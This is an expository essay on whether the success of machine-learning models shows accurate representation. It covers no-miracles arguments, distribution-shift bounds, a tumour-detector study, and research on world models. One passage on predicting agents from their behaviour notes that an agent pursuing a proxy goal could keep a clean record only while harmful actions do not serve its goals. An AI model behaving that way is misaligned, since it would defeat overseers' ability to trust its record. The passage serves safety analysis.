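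With these changes, the argument says that a successful AI model probably represents its target accurately. Their worked figures concern theories, but the arithmetic is the same for models. Suppose accurate models succeed with probability 0.9, inaccurate ones succeed with probability 0.1, and 30% of all models succeed. Then the share of accurate models is (0.3 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.25, and the chance that a successful model is accurate is 0.9 × 0.25 / 0.3 = 0.75. If only 15% succeed, the share of accurate models is 0.05 / 0.8 = 0.0625, and the chance falls to 0.9 × 0.0625 / 0.15 = 0.375. In a field with 1,600 models the counts would be:

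| Share that succeed | Accurate models | Accurate and successful | Inaccurate and successful | Successful models that are accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 400 | 360 | 120 | 75% |
| 15% | 100 | 90 | 150 | 37.5% |

If fewer than 18% of models are accurate, most successful models are inaccurate, even though an accurate model is nine times as likely to succeed as an inaccurate one.

The result depends even more on how often inaccurate models succeed. If the overall success rate stays at 30% but inaccurate models succeed a quarter of the time instead of a tenth, the share of accurate models drops to about 8%, and the chance that a successful model is accurate drops from 75% to 23%. Nobody has measured how often inaccurate AI models succeed, and the rate depends on the test. Few inaccurate models pass a hard test, but many pass one that rewards some accidental regularity in the data.

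The overall rate of success is also hard to measure. Developers often train many versions of a model and publish the best, so a count of published models would overstate how often models succeed. Dawid and Hartmann compare selecting a theory because it succeeded to picking out the winning lottery ticket after the draw, when its win is no surprise.

Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel use AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, as their main case. If it systematically misrepresented proteins, for instance by breaking geometrical rules that all physical structures obey, it would be unlikely to predict them as well as it does. Its designers call some of its internal tables "representations". *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) separates two uses of that word: a thing that stands for something else, and a pattern of activity that plays a part in the processing.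 It warns that many attempts to interpret networks assume the first kind of representation where no one has established it, which makes their results unfalsifiable and probably spurious.

### Quasi-representation

Two of the three philosophers have since weakened the claim. The talk *What's hidden inside predictively successful deep learning models?* raised two doubts about whether the 2024 version was as plausible as the traditional argument. In *Explaining AI's successes* (2026), Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel conclude only that successful models contain quasi-representations, things that would count as representations if they were about something. A tree's rings, for example, correspond to past rainfall, though the tree doesn't use them to refer to rain. The paper's own example is GraphCast, an AI system for global weather forecasting.

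The new argument avoids the dispute over whether a network can mean anything. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel say that anti-realists can accept it too, because quasi-representation can be understood in a thin way. This weaker notion suits the question of reliance, since a forecast needs internal states that correspond to the weather, whether or not they also refer to it. But a thin correspondence may hold only for the conditions in the training data. Rowbottom and Curtis-Trudel defend their argument against the charge of triviality, but the charge has some force here, because any model that gets its test cases right has something inside that corresponds to those cases. Its success on them doesn't settle whether the correspondence extends to new conditions, which is what a user in those conditions needs to know.

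### Prediction and accommodation

In *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, Pizzochero and Ratti (2026) object to the argument's idea of success. Philosophers have argued over whether evidence counts for more if a theory predicts it than if the theory accommodates it since William Whewell and John Stuart Mill disagreed about the question in the nineteenth century. Pizzochero and Ratti adopt Roger White's definitions. A theory that implies a fact accommodates it if someone built the theory to imply it, and predicts it otherwise. Einstein's general relativity implied that the Sun would bend starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expedition later confirmed it. The agreement would have impressed people less if Einstein had adjusted the theory to imply the bending.

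Pizzochero and Ratti call a trained model's correct output an accommodation if training selected the model to give that output for that input, and a prediction otherwise. They argue that a right answer on an unseen input can still be an accommodation, because training selects a model for patterns, not for individual inputs. By a pattern they mean what Daniel Dennett called a real pattern, a regularity that lets us describe some data more briefly than by listing every detail. An unseen input from the same distribution as the training data contains the same patterns, so a right answer on it is purely an accommodation. An input from a different distribution shares only some of those patterns, so a right answer on it is part accommodation and part prediction. If it shared none, only luck could make the answer right.

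Defenders of the no-miracles argument for AI face a dilemma. If success means novel prediction in the strict sense, AI models almost never achieve it. If success also includes right answers on shifted data, most of it is accommodation, and Pizzochero and Ratti say that training explains accommodated success without any miracle.

### A tumour detector at two hospitals

To illustrate the account, Pizzochero and Ratti trained a small image-recognition network, ResNet18, to decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains breast cancer that has spread. Two Dutch hospitals, Radboud University Medical Center and Canisius Wilhelmina Hospital, each supplied ten slides on which pathologists had marked the tumours. The hospitals prepared and stained their slides differently. The researchers trained the network on patches from Radboud, held out two of its ten slides for testing, and repeated the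 process with five random seeds.

They measured performance by the area under the curve, as with the pneumonia models. Here it is the probability that the network ranks a random tumour patch above a random healthy one. It was 0.98 on the held-out Radboud slides and 0.94 on all 34,904 patches from Canisius. They conclude that the network learned some features peculiar to Radboud's slides and others that mark tumours at both hospitals.

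To estimate how far each output from Canisius leans towards prediction, they look at how the network encodes the patches. Just before its final layer, the network turns each patch into a list of 512 numbers, and patches that it treats alike get similar lists. Pizzochero and Ratti scale every list to length 1 and define the prediction score of a new patch x as

S(x) = (average distance from x to its k nearest training patches) / √2.

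Two lists can be at most √2 apart, so the score runs from 0, for a patch the network encodes exactly like one it trained on, to 1, for a patch whose encoding has nothing in common with that of any training patch. With k = 10, the median score was 0.11 for correct outputs and 0.19 for wrong ones, and nine in ten correct outputs scored below 0.21. The network was also less confident about patches with higher scores. Pizzochero and Ratti infer that most of the network's successes are close to accommodation and that it tends to fail where its outputs come closest to prediction.

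They then ran a similar check on ESM-2, a 650-million-parameter model that processes protein sequences much as a language model processes text. Its training data date from 2021 or earlier. They took 300 proteins that entered a curated database in 2026, hid 15% of each sequence at random and had the model fill the gaps. Its 5,583 correct answers had a median score of 0.17 with k = 10. They couldn't process the whole training set, so they measured distances to a sample of 10,000 older sequences. A larger sample could only bring the nearest neighbours closer, so the true scores are no higher than those measured.

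### What the experiments can support

These scores have no fixed reference point. Pizzochero and Ratti report that correct outputs on held-out patches from Radboud had median scores from 0.10 (k = 1) to 0.18 (k = 1,000), compared with 0.10 and 0.19 at Canisius. They take this as further evidence that the successes at Canisius are accommodations. The score also barely differs between the two hospitals, although the model performed worse at Canisius. For ESM-2, Pizzochero and Ratti report scores only for correct outputs. They also give no score for a protein unlike anything in the training data, so it is hard to say whether 0.17 is low.

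The score's other weakness is that it measures distance in the network's own encoding. A network that had learned to respond only to the features of tumours, and not to staining, would encode tumour patches from every hospital in nearly the same way. Its right answers would all have low scores, so the account would class them as accommodations, even though this is the network a realist would most want. A network that had learned to treat a certain shade of purple as a sign of cancer could give healthy tissue from a hospital that uses more dye the same encoding as Radboud's tumours, and so be confidently wrong with a low score. In the experiment, wrong outputs did score higher on the whole, but half of them scored 0.19 or less, which is within the range of most correct ones. The link between score and confidence is less informative than it looks, because the network computes its confidence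 from the same 512 numbers that the score is based on.

The classifier is only an illustration and can't support a claim about the "most successful outputs" of machine-learning models. The evidence covers one kind of tissue and ten slides from each of two hospitals in one country, and the published scores come from a single trained network. Thousands of patches cut from the same ten slides are also much weaker evidence than thousands of patches from different patients. The fall in the area under the curve from 0.98 to 0.94 may understate the loss of performance in a laboratory, because this measure depends only on how the network ranks patches. If different staining raised the network's score for every patch by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, but a laboratory that flags everything above a fixed threshold would get many more false alarms.

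The experiment does support a narrower point. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that success under a distribution shift is better evidence than success on familiar data, because a network that relied on Radboud's staining would do just as well on new patches from Radboud. The frequency argument supports the same conclusion. Suppose a quarter of such networks track tumours accurately and pass a test with probability 0.9, while the rest rely on staining. If the rest also pass with probability 0.9 at Radboud, passing there leaves the chance that a network is accurate at 25%. If they pass with probability only 0.1 at Canisius, passing there raises it to 75%. The calculation doesn't depend on whether we call the right answers predictions or accommodations.

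This weakens the second half of the dilemma. Training at Radboud explains why a network does well on Radboud's patches, but not why it also does well at Canisius, since the same training could have produced a network that relied on staining and failed there. Leplin's answer to van Fraassen applies too. The training history explains how developers came to have a successful network, but the realist is asking what makes it succeed. Pizzochero and Ratti themselves say that right answers at Canisius should raise our confidence that the network has captured patterns underlying tumours. But that conclusion covers only the patterns that the two hospitals share. A third hospital might differ from both in a way the comparison didn't test, such as the scanner.

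Pizzochero and Ratti also class success on training patches and success on held-out patches alike as accommodation, because both sets contain the same patterns. But a network that has memorized its training patches and one that has learned a general rule will both be right about those patches, while only the second will be right about held-out ones. Success on held-out patches therefore rules out pure memorization, which users have good reason to want to know.

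### Whether general relativity is different

Pizzochero and Ratti's argument faces the objection that it would turn every prediction into an accommodation, because even general relativity's prediction about starlight depended on regularities in the data Einstein had. They reply that Einstein's theory had to fit the data and also satisfy principles that didn't come from the data. One is the equivalence principle, which says that nobody in a small closed room could tell whether gravity or acceleration was pressing them to the floor. Part of what the theory implies about starlight rests on these principles. In machine learning, the constraints besides the data are generic, so a model's predictions rest almost entirely on patterns in the training data.

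The contrast is a matter of degree, and it is weaker on both sides than they suggest. The equivalence principle rested partly on observation, since experiments had long shown that bodies of different weights and materials fall at the same rate. Some networks, meanwhile, do contain knowledge of their subject. AlphaFold 2 uses the fact that related proteins fold in similar ways, and it enforces the triangle inequality, the rule that no side of a triangle is longer than the other two combined. Even when training the tumour detector, Pizzochero and Ratti randomly flipped the patches and varied their brightness and colour, which in effect built in the principle that a tumour is still a tumour when the stain looks different. Stain colour can vary between hospitals, so part of the success at Canisius may be due to a principle that people supplied.

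The contrast still matters for reliance, because Einstein's principles were explicit enough for physicists to work out what the theory implied about light passing the Sun before anyone had measured it. They also knew which assumption would be in doubt if the measurement disagreed. Nobody can work out from the tumour detector's training how well it will do at a third hospital. AlphaFold 2 falls in between, because its designers can state the constraints they built in but not what it learned.

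### Idealised toy models

If success is weak evidence that a model resembles the world, one response is that it doesn't have to. Sullivan, in *Do ML models represent their targets?*, argues that machine-learning models used in science work as highly idealised toy models. Her example is Thomas Schelling's checkerboard, where counters stand for residents who move when too few of their neighbours are like them. The board ends up segregated even when each resident wants only a certain share of similar neighbours. The board resembles no real city, because moving costs nothing and institutional racism doesn't exist on it. Yet it supports the true claim that mild preferences make real cities susceptible to segregation.

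Sullivan borrows James Nguyen's view that a model represents its target if, with a suitable translation, it lets us draw true conclusions about that target. An ordinary photograph of Barack Obama and one with the colours inverted carry the same information for someone who knows how to reverse the inversion. She applies this view to the melanoma network, whose developers resized and altered the skin photographs. The altered images look less like moles, but the right translation lets us draw the same conclusions about the moles. Philosophers who insist that representation requires similarity can still accept her other argument, that a false assumption in a model can be useful without representing anything.

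This explains how scientists can learn from a network built very differently from its subject, but it is less help to someone deciding whether to act on an output. Schelling's model gives what philosophers call a how-possibly explanation: it shows how segregation could arise, but people don't use it to forecast which streets in Chicago will change. Sullivan says that most machine-learning models also explain only how something could happen, unless outside evidence reduces link uncertainty. Such a model can suggest a hypothesis for scientists to test, but a pathologist using the tumour detector wants to know whether the patch on the slide contains tumour.

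Sullivan also counts using a model on data unlike its training data as an idealisation, because doing so treats the new cases as if they were like the old ones. Whether to rely on a model beyond its tested domain then depends on whether that false assumption is harmless, and she leaves a full account of when idealisations fail for later work. People can go through the assumptions in Schelling's segregation model one by one and ask, for instance, what happens in a city where moving is expensive, but nobody has a comparable list for a neural network.

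*Digging deeper with deep learning?* returns to the objection from Sullivan's critics that a model seems to give understanding only if people can understand the model itself. Sullivan concedes that nobody may know the right translation for a given network, and that this may be where opacity starts to matter. According to *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026), philosophers of science have recently debated whether deep networks represent their targets. Experiments can answer this question more directly when researchers already know the true rule and can look for it inside the trained model.

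## What can be proved about performance on a new distribution

Some mathematical results about test scores apply to every model, whether or not anyone knows how it works. They give instrumentalists a firm guarantee within the tested domain, but any guarantee outside it depends on an assumption that the original test cannot check.

### What a test set guarantees

Suppose a developer tests a model on n cases that come independently from one distribution. The test gives an error rate for those cases, and the developer wants the true error rate, meaning the share the model would get wrong over the whole distribution. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits the chance that the two rates differ by t or more:

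chance of a gap of t or more ≤ 2 × e^(−2nt²).

If n is 10,000, setting the right-hand side to 5% gives t = 0.0136, so 10,000 cases are enough to estimate the error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. The formula does not depend on the size of the model or the difficulty of the task. Halving the margin takes four times as many cases.

The inequality gives a wider margin than necessary when errors are rare. For a method that misreads 13 of MNIST's 10,000 test digits, it puts the true error rate between 0 and 1.5%, while an exact calculation from the count puts it between about 0.07% and 0.22%. The guarantee also covers only the average error rate over all cases. If 5% of 10,000 test cases are asthma patients, only 500 cases come from that group, and the margin for them is about 6 percentage points.

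The formula also holds only if developers didn't use the test cases to choose the model. Suppose 1,000 models guess at random on 10,000 yes–no questions. Each has a true accuracy of 50%, but the best of them will probably score about 51.6%. If all k candidates are fixed before anyone sees the scores, replacing the 2 in the formula with 2k corrects for this. The margin then grows to 2.3 points for 1,000 models and 3.0 for a million. The correction doesn't cover developers who revise their models after seeing the scores or train on the test cases. A model that has memorized the answers can score 100% on the test and be useless on new cases.

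Within these limits, the instrumentalist is right that no explanation is needed, but the inequality does not bound performance on cases from a different distribution.

### A bound for a different distribution

The best-known result for a new distribution comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider models that answer yes or no, and a class of rules from which training picks one. For every rule in the class,

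new error ≤ old error + ½d + λ.

The old error is the rule's error rate on the old distribution. Any two rules in the class disagree on some fraction of old inputs and some fraction of new ones, and ½d is the largest difference between those two fractions over all pairs. λ is the smallest sum of old error and new error that any single rule in the class achieves.

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with that smallest total. If the model gets a new case wrong, either h* also gets it wrong or the two disagree, so the model's new error is at most h*'s new error plus their rate of disagreement on new inputs. That rate is at most ½d higher than on old inputs. On old inputs, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their old errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, since h*'s old and new errors add up to λ.

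An invented blood test illustrates the sizes involved. A model flags patients as ill if their reading is in the top two of four bands. The class contains every rule that flags all readings from some band upwards, plus the rule that flags nobody. The new hospital could be either of the two in the last columns.

| Reading | Patients, old hospital | Patients, new hospital | Ill, old hospital | Ill, new hospital (first case) | Ill, new hospital (second case) |
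|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Lower middle | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Upper middle | 20% | 20% | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| High | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The old error is 30% × 10% plus 20% × 10%, which is 5%. Two rules of this kind disagree about a run of neighbouring bands, and the largest difference between the hospitals in any run's share of patients is 10 points, so ½d is 10%. λ is the lowest total error that a single rule can achieve across the two hospitals. In the first case the model's rule is the best for both, with 5% error at each, so λ is 10%. The bound on the new error is then 5% + 10% + 10%, or 25%, and the true error is 5%. In the second case readings in the upper middle band no longer indicate illness, perhaps because the new laboratory calibrates its machine differently. λ rises to 26% and the bound to 41%, and the true error is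 21%.

The two cases look identical until patients at the new hospital have been diagnosed. The old test gives the old error, and unlabelled readings (readings without diagnoses) give ½d. For more complicated inputs, Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating this kind of distance by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. The better it does, the further apart the distributions are. Only λ requires diagnoses from both hospitals. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in many applications, such as moving a spam filter to a new user, because people get different mail but mostly agree on what spam is. That expectation is a belief about what makes a message spam, and the filter's test score can't support it.

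For large networks the bound is usually uninformative, even if λ is zero. Estimating ½d from samples requires an allowance for chance, which grows with the class's VC dimension, the largest number of cases that its rules can label in every possible way. For the blood-test rules the VC dimension is 1, and with 10,000 unlabelled readings from each hospital the published formula adds about 19 points. A class with a VC dimension of a million needs about 670 million inputs from each distribution to bring the allowance below 100%. If the class is flexible, ½d itself can also reach its maximum. If some network of the same type could tell Radboud's slides from Canisius's perfectly by their stain, ½d would be 100%, and the bound would allow the tumour detector to be wrong every time at Canisius. Its ranking of patches there was in fact only slightly worse, so a large bound is not evidence that a model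 will fail.

### When the link between input and outcome stays the same

A stronger assumption gives a tighter bound. In the lecture *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David (2012) defines C as the smallest ratio, across all inputs, of an input's frequency in the old distribution to its frequency in the new one. If outcomes depend on inputs in the same way in both distributions, the error on the new distribution is at most the error on the old one divided by C.

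In the blood test, high readings make up 10% of results at the old hospital and 20% at the new one, so C is ½ and the new error is at most 10%. The model's error on each band stays the same and no band becomes more than twice as common, so the total error can at most double. This bound is much better than 25%, and using it doesn't require knowing why the reading indicates illness. But it doesn't hold in the second case, where the link has changed and the error is 21%. If the new hospital had patients with readings that never occurred at the old one, C would be zero and there would be no bound. For photographs, where hardly any exact input occurs twice, the ratio is very hard to estimate.

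An unchanged link between readings and outcomes does not by itself guarantee any accuracy on new patients. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) shows this with a construction like this one. Old patients have readings 1, 3, 5, ..., 1,999, and all are healthy. New patients have readings 0, 2, 4, ..., 1,998, and all are ill. Each reading always goes with the same outcome, so the link hasn't changed. Any range of readings contains almost the same share of old patients as of new ones, so ½d is about 0.1%. Yet a rule that flags nobody is right about every old patient and wrong about every new one. The bound still holds because λ is about 100%.

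This limitation provably applies to every learning method that lacks known outcomes from the new distribution. An unchanged link plus either a small distance or a small λ isn't enough. Reweighting the old cases to resemble the new ones is also unreliable, because it helps in some tasks and does great harm in others that look the same in the training data.

Few illnesses alternate between odd and even readings, but a guarantee must still rule out such patterns. Ben-David's lecture describes one way to do this, by assuming that nearby cases mostly have the same outcome and that the boundaries between outcomes run through regions with few cases. With this assumption, an unchanged link and a limit on C, he and his co-workers proved a guarantee for a simple method that gives each new case the label of the nearest old one.

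Ben-David and Urner prove in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, without such smoothness, the number of cases needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, even when the learner knows a small class of rules that contains a perfect one for the new distribution. According to the version in the lecture, with N possible inputs some problems need at least √((1 − 2(ε + δ))N) cases, from the old and new distributions combined, to reach an error below ε with probability 1 − δ. Black-and-white images of 100 pixels have 2^100 possible inputs, so with ε and δ both at 10%, the minimum is about 870 trillion cases. This bound is for the hardest problems, and real images are far from arbitrary.

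### What unlabelled data cannot reveal

Training a network so that its internal encodings of old and new inputs have the same distribution removes the distance term, but the network can still fail on the new inputs. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) give an example in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. Old inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the right answer is yes above −½. New inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the right answer is yes below 1½. A rule that answers yes between −½ and 1½ is right about all of them. Now encode every old input by adding 1 and every new input by subtracting 1. Both sets are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no measure of distance can separate them. But the right answer is yes in the upper half for old inputs and in the lower half for new ones, so any rule that uses only the encoding is wrong about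 each point in exactly one of the two distributions. Its old and new errors add up to 100%, so if it makes no errors on old inputs, it gets every new input wrong. The encoding has raised λ from 0 to 100%, and a distance score like Pizzochero and Ratti's would not detect the problem.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that estimating how badly a model will do on a new distribution is, in general, no easier than improving its performance there. Even someone who knows the old distribution and the new inputs completely can work out an arbitrary model's new accuracy only if some further assumption fixes how the new outcomes depend on the new inputs.

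They illustrate this with two common assumptions that give different answers for the same data, and the point also comes out with whole numbers. At the old hospital half the patients are ill. A test is positive for 90% of the ill and 30% of the healthy, and the model calls a patient ill when the test is positive, so its error is 20%. At the new hospital only 360 of 1,000 patients test positive. There are two ways to read this:

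- A positive test means the same as before. At the old hospital a quarter of patients with positive tests were healthy and an eighth of those with negative tests were ill, so the model makes 90 + 80 = 170 errors.
- The illness has become rarer, and the test responds to ill and healthy people as before. Then 100 patients are ill, because 90% of 100 plus 30% of 900 is 360. The model misses 10 of them and flags 270 healthy people, which makes 280 errors.

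Testing another million patients without diagnosing them would make the 36% more precise but wouldn't help to choose between 17% and 28%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about prediction sets, in which a model gives several possible answers instead of one. A doctor who knows that the illness is less common in the new town can choose between the two figures without knowing how the model works, as in the asthma case.

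Garg and colleagues then propose a method that often works anyway. They choose a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases below it equals the model's error rate on those cases. They predict that the error rate on new cases will equal the share of new cases below the same threshold. Across several image and text datasets, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Garg and colleagues stress that, like every such method, it must fail for some shifts.

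David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem of 1996, the most general of these negative results, shows that no learning method beats any other on unseen inputs when we average equally over every possible rule for assigning answers. Suppose there are eight possible inputs, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen the right answers for five. The other three answers have eight possible combinations, all consistent with what the learner has seen. Whatever it predicts for those three, it gets an average of one and a half right if we weight the eight combinations equally.

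The theorem is limited because it averages equally over all the rules it counts. Most of those rules have no pattern, and nobody believes the world is equally likely to follow any of them. The theorem also applies to every learner, so a scientist with an explanation does no better than a network under the same average. Realists therefore can't use it to show that explanations generalize and black boxes don't.

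For an instrumentalist, the easiest way around all these results is to validate the model at the new site. In the blood-test example, 400 diagnoses at the new hospital would be enough, by Hoeffding's inequality, to estimate the error to within 6.8 points and so distinguish an error of 5% from one of 21%. Where validation is impossible, as with the untried policies that Cox and Lucas had in mind, the user must rely on reasons to think that the link will hold. Explanations are useful because they supply such reasons, although a wrong explanation would supply them just as readily.

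### What behaviour reveals about an agent's next choice

People who rely on an agent, a system that chooses actions, want to know what it will choose in conditions where nobody has watched it. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how much of this an observer can work out from the agent's past behaviour alone. They assume that the agent acts as if it had a world model, an internal representation of the causes and effects in its surroundings. They also assume that this model is grounded, meaning that it gives the right probabilities for the effects of each decision in the observed environment, and that the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility according to the model. Expected utility is the probability-weighted average of utility, a score for how good an outcome is.

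Their example is a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, here A and B. There are five equally common types of patient, and the observer can't see anyone's type. A blood-pressure indicator is 1 for types 1 and 4 and 0 for the others. The observer knows how often patients with each indicator value do well on each treatment. Then the AI meets patients who take a second drug that fixes the indicator at 1. Two world models agree on everything observed so far but differ about these patients:

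| Patient type | Indicator without the drug | Does well without the drug (A / B) | With the drug, first model (A / B) | With the drug, second model (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no / yes | no / yes | no / yes |
| 2 | 0 | no / yes | no / no | yes / no |
| 3 | 0 | yes / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| 4 | 1 | yes / yes | yes / yes | yes / yes |
| 5 | 0 | no / no | no / yes | yes / no |
| Share doing well | | 40% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 80% / 40% |

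Without the drug, an agent with either model prefers B. With the drug, it still chooses B if it has the first model, but chooses A if it has the second. The models agree about types 1 and 4, whose indicator was already 1. They differ about the other three because nobody has seen patients of those types with an indicator of 1.

To cover every possible model, Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest advantage each treatment could have in the agent's estimation. Types 1 and 4 make up 40% of patients. All of them do well on B, and half of them (20% of all patients) do well on A. The other 60% could respond in any way to either treatment. In the worst case for B, none of that 60% does well on B and all of them do well on A, so B's advantage is 0.4 − (0.2 + 0.6) = −0.4. In the worst case for A, its advantage is 0.2 − (0.4 + 0.6) = −0.8. An observer can exclude a treatment only if the other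 has a worst-case advantage above zero. Neither does, so the observer can't exclude either one.

The same arithmetic shows that an agent becomes more predictable as the new conditions become more common in the old distribution. B's advantage among patients whose indicator was already 1 is 0.2, counted as a share of all patients, and the unknown part can move it by up to 0.6 in either direction. If the indicator had been 1 for 90% of patients, B's overall advantage would have been between 0.1 and 0.3, and the observer could have been sure that the agent would choose B.

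The result depends on knowing exactly what the drug does. If the observer and the AI know only that something about blood pressure has changed, the worst-case advantage is −1 for every pair of choices, whatever the record, so the observer can't use the AI's behaviour to rule out any choice. Partial information about the new environment helps a little. For example, if the AI moves to older patients, of whom 90% have an indicator of 1 compared with 40% before, and nobody knows why, the lower bounds on the advantage are −0.55 and −1.

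Observations in several environments tighten the bounds, especially when some of them involve the same change. Causal knowledge also helps. Suppose that no hidden factor affects both the indicator and the outcome, and that the agent's model reflects this. Patients given the drug must then respond like patients whose indicator was already 1, of whom all do well on B and half do well on A. The agent's expected advantage for B is exactly 0.5, so the observer can rule out A without seeing any patients on the drug. Bellot and colleagues prove a weaker version in which a third measured variable accounts for the link. The causal assumption lets the observer draw a conclusion that no amount of extra data from the old environment could support, which is a small example of what the realist claims. The assumption concerns both the patients and the agent's beliefs, so it needs support of its own.

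### Whether agents maximise expected utility

The usual argument for treating agents as maximisers comes from coherence theorems. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes these as deriving utility maximisation from axioms about an agent's preferences, such as the axiom that forbids preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. It also notes a serious drawback of this view, which assumes unlimited computing power. An agent would have to update its probabilities exactly and compare exponentially many possible futures, which no real system does.

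Bellot and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption of consistent, rational behaviour may be unrealistic for some systems, so they relax it. If the agent notices the difference between two options only when it exceeds some threshold, the observer can exclude an option only when the alternative's worst-case advantage exceeds that threshold. They relax their other assumptions similarly. If the agent's probabilities can be off by up to 0.1, on a standard measure of the difference between distributions, the bounds fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the agent pursues a stand-in for health that agrees with the real measure in at least 90% of the cases where the patient does well, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If nobody knows how the stand-in relates to the real measure, both bounds are −1 and the record is uninformative.

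The negative results still hold if we weaken the assumption that the agent is a perfect maximiser, because an observer who can't predict a perfect maximiser from its behaviour can't predict a larger group that also includes imperfect ones. The positive results may not hold, because an agent that sometimes errs or acts on habit could make choices that would be irrational for a maximiser.

An agent could be more predictable under a different assumption. Developers might train a system never to take certain harmful actions, whatever their expected utility, and if the training worked, an observer could rule out those actions in every setting. But a system without such a rule would also have a record free of harmful actions if they hadn't yet served its goals. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as knowledge of how the training shapes motives. *Math for AI safety* says that a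 theory able to predict an agent's effective utility function from its training "would be an important advance in AI safety", which implies that nobody has one yet.

The bounds also assume unlimited data and no feedback loops, and they leave out anything an agent might say about its own plans, which may not match what it does. They give ranges of possibilities without probabilities. An observer with reason to think the first world model far more likely than the second could expect treatment B, though not with certainty.

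### Broad success requires a model of the environment

Bellot and colleagues find that success in one environment is consistent with many world models. In two earlier results, members of the same group derived a specific model from success across many conditions.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent that can still solve a decision task when conditions change must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data, whatever its architecture or training method. *General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for agents that achieve a wide range of goals, including some that take many steps.

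An agent's choices can encode probabilities. Suppose an agent must choose between betting that a treatment will work in at most k of ten patients and betting that it will work in more. If the true success rate is 70%, a competent agent takes the second bet for every k up to 6 and the first bet from 7 onwards. An observer can infer from this switch that the agent treats the success rate as between about 65% and 74%. With 100 patients, the switch comes at k = 70 and the range shrinks to about one percentage point. If an agent gets all such choices right, its behaviour encodes the probability, whether or not anything inside it looks like a number. In the same sense, an agent that gets enough choices right about enough events has a model of its environment.

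Like the no-miracles argument, this theorem lets us infer a correct representation from success, but it is a proof and needs no estimate of how common accurate models are. Its premise, that the agent succeeds across the relevant changes, is much stronger than a good test score. An agent may pass every test at one hospital and still have either of the two models of the blood-pressure drug. To apply the theorem, we would first have to know that the agent succeeds across those changes, which is what a user wants to find out. The theorem is more useful in reverse, because it implies that an agent without a causal model of its environment must fail under some of the changes, though it doesn't identify which ones.

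Richens and colleagues also caution that their result shows only that the agent's choices encode a model, not that the agent plans with it or knows anything. Their proof covers only environments that the agent can observe completely, although *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to partly hidden and random environments. The result doesn't apply to an agent that looks only one step ahead, which can do well without encoding how its surroundings respond to a sequence of actions.

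Realists can conclude from these proofs that an agent can't be reliable across the board without a correct model of its environment. Instrumentalists can point out that developers can get such a model by selecting agents for success in varied conditions, without designing the model or being able to read it. Richens and colleagues note that training an agent to generalize over many real-world tasks is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of the world. Where confounding, limited data or unpredictability make such a model impossible to learn, no training method can guarantee success on tasks with a long series of steps.

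## Experiments on models trained where the true rule is known

Researchers can compare a model with the true rule if they generate the training data themselves. They can't do this for a tumour detector, because nobody has written down the true rule for recognising tumours. In these experiments, they pick a rule, such as the law of gravity or the rules of a board game, and train a model on examples that follow it. They check that the model predicts new examples well, then give it a different task that anyone who knew the rule could do. If it fails, its earlier success probably depended on something other than the rule. Most of the models are transformers, the type of network behind current language models, which learn to predict the next item in a sequence from the items before it.

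### Taxi routes and detours

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, wrote turn-by-turn directions between the start and end points of Manhattan taxi rides. The true rule is the street map, with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A transformer trained on 2.9 million shortest routes almost always predicted a legal next turn. When given pairs of start and end points it had never seen, it produced the shortest possible route 97% of the time.

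The researchers then added detours. At each step, with a set probability, they replaced the model's turn with a random legal one that still left a way to the destination. They did the same with transformers trained on two other kinds of route. The share of valid routes was:

| Training routes | No detours | 1% per step | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
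| Shortest, with varied traffic | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

A shortest route in the training data has about 40 items, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each step, roughly a third of such routes would have at least one. If the test routes were about as long, the first model failed on most of the routes with detours.

The second and third models are the same size, so size doesn't explain the difference. The third had almost three times as much data, but the content of the data probably matters more. Random walks pass through places where no sensible driver would go, so a detour leaves the model somewhere its training data covered.

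The third model had not recovered the street map, though. Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, adding a false street only when a route needed one. They chose the starts and destinations at random from the whole street network, not from the taxi records, and 20% of the model's routes were invalid. The resulting map had some streets running in impossible directions and others that would have to pass over their neighbours. Real routes with errors added at the same rate gave a map much closer to the true one.

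An imaginary game shows why the next-turn test missed this. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000 discs, and a move is legal unless the column is full. A program that picks a column at random, without looking at the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model that is right about every next step in every state has recovered the whole rule, but in this game a program can be nearly always right without knowing anything about the state.

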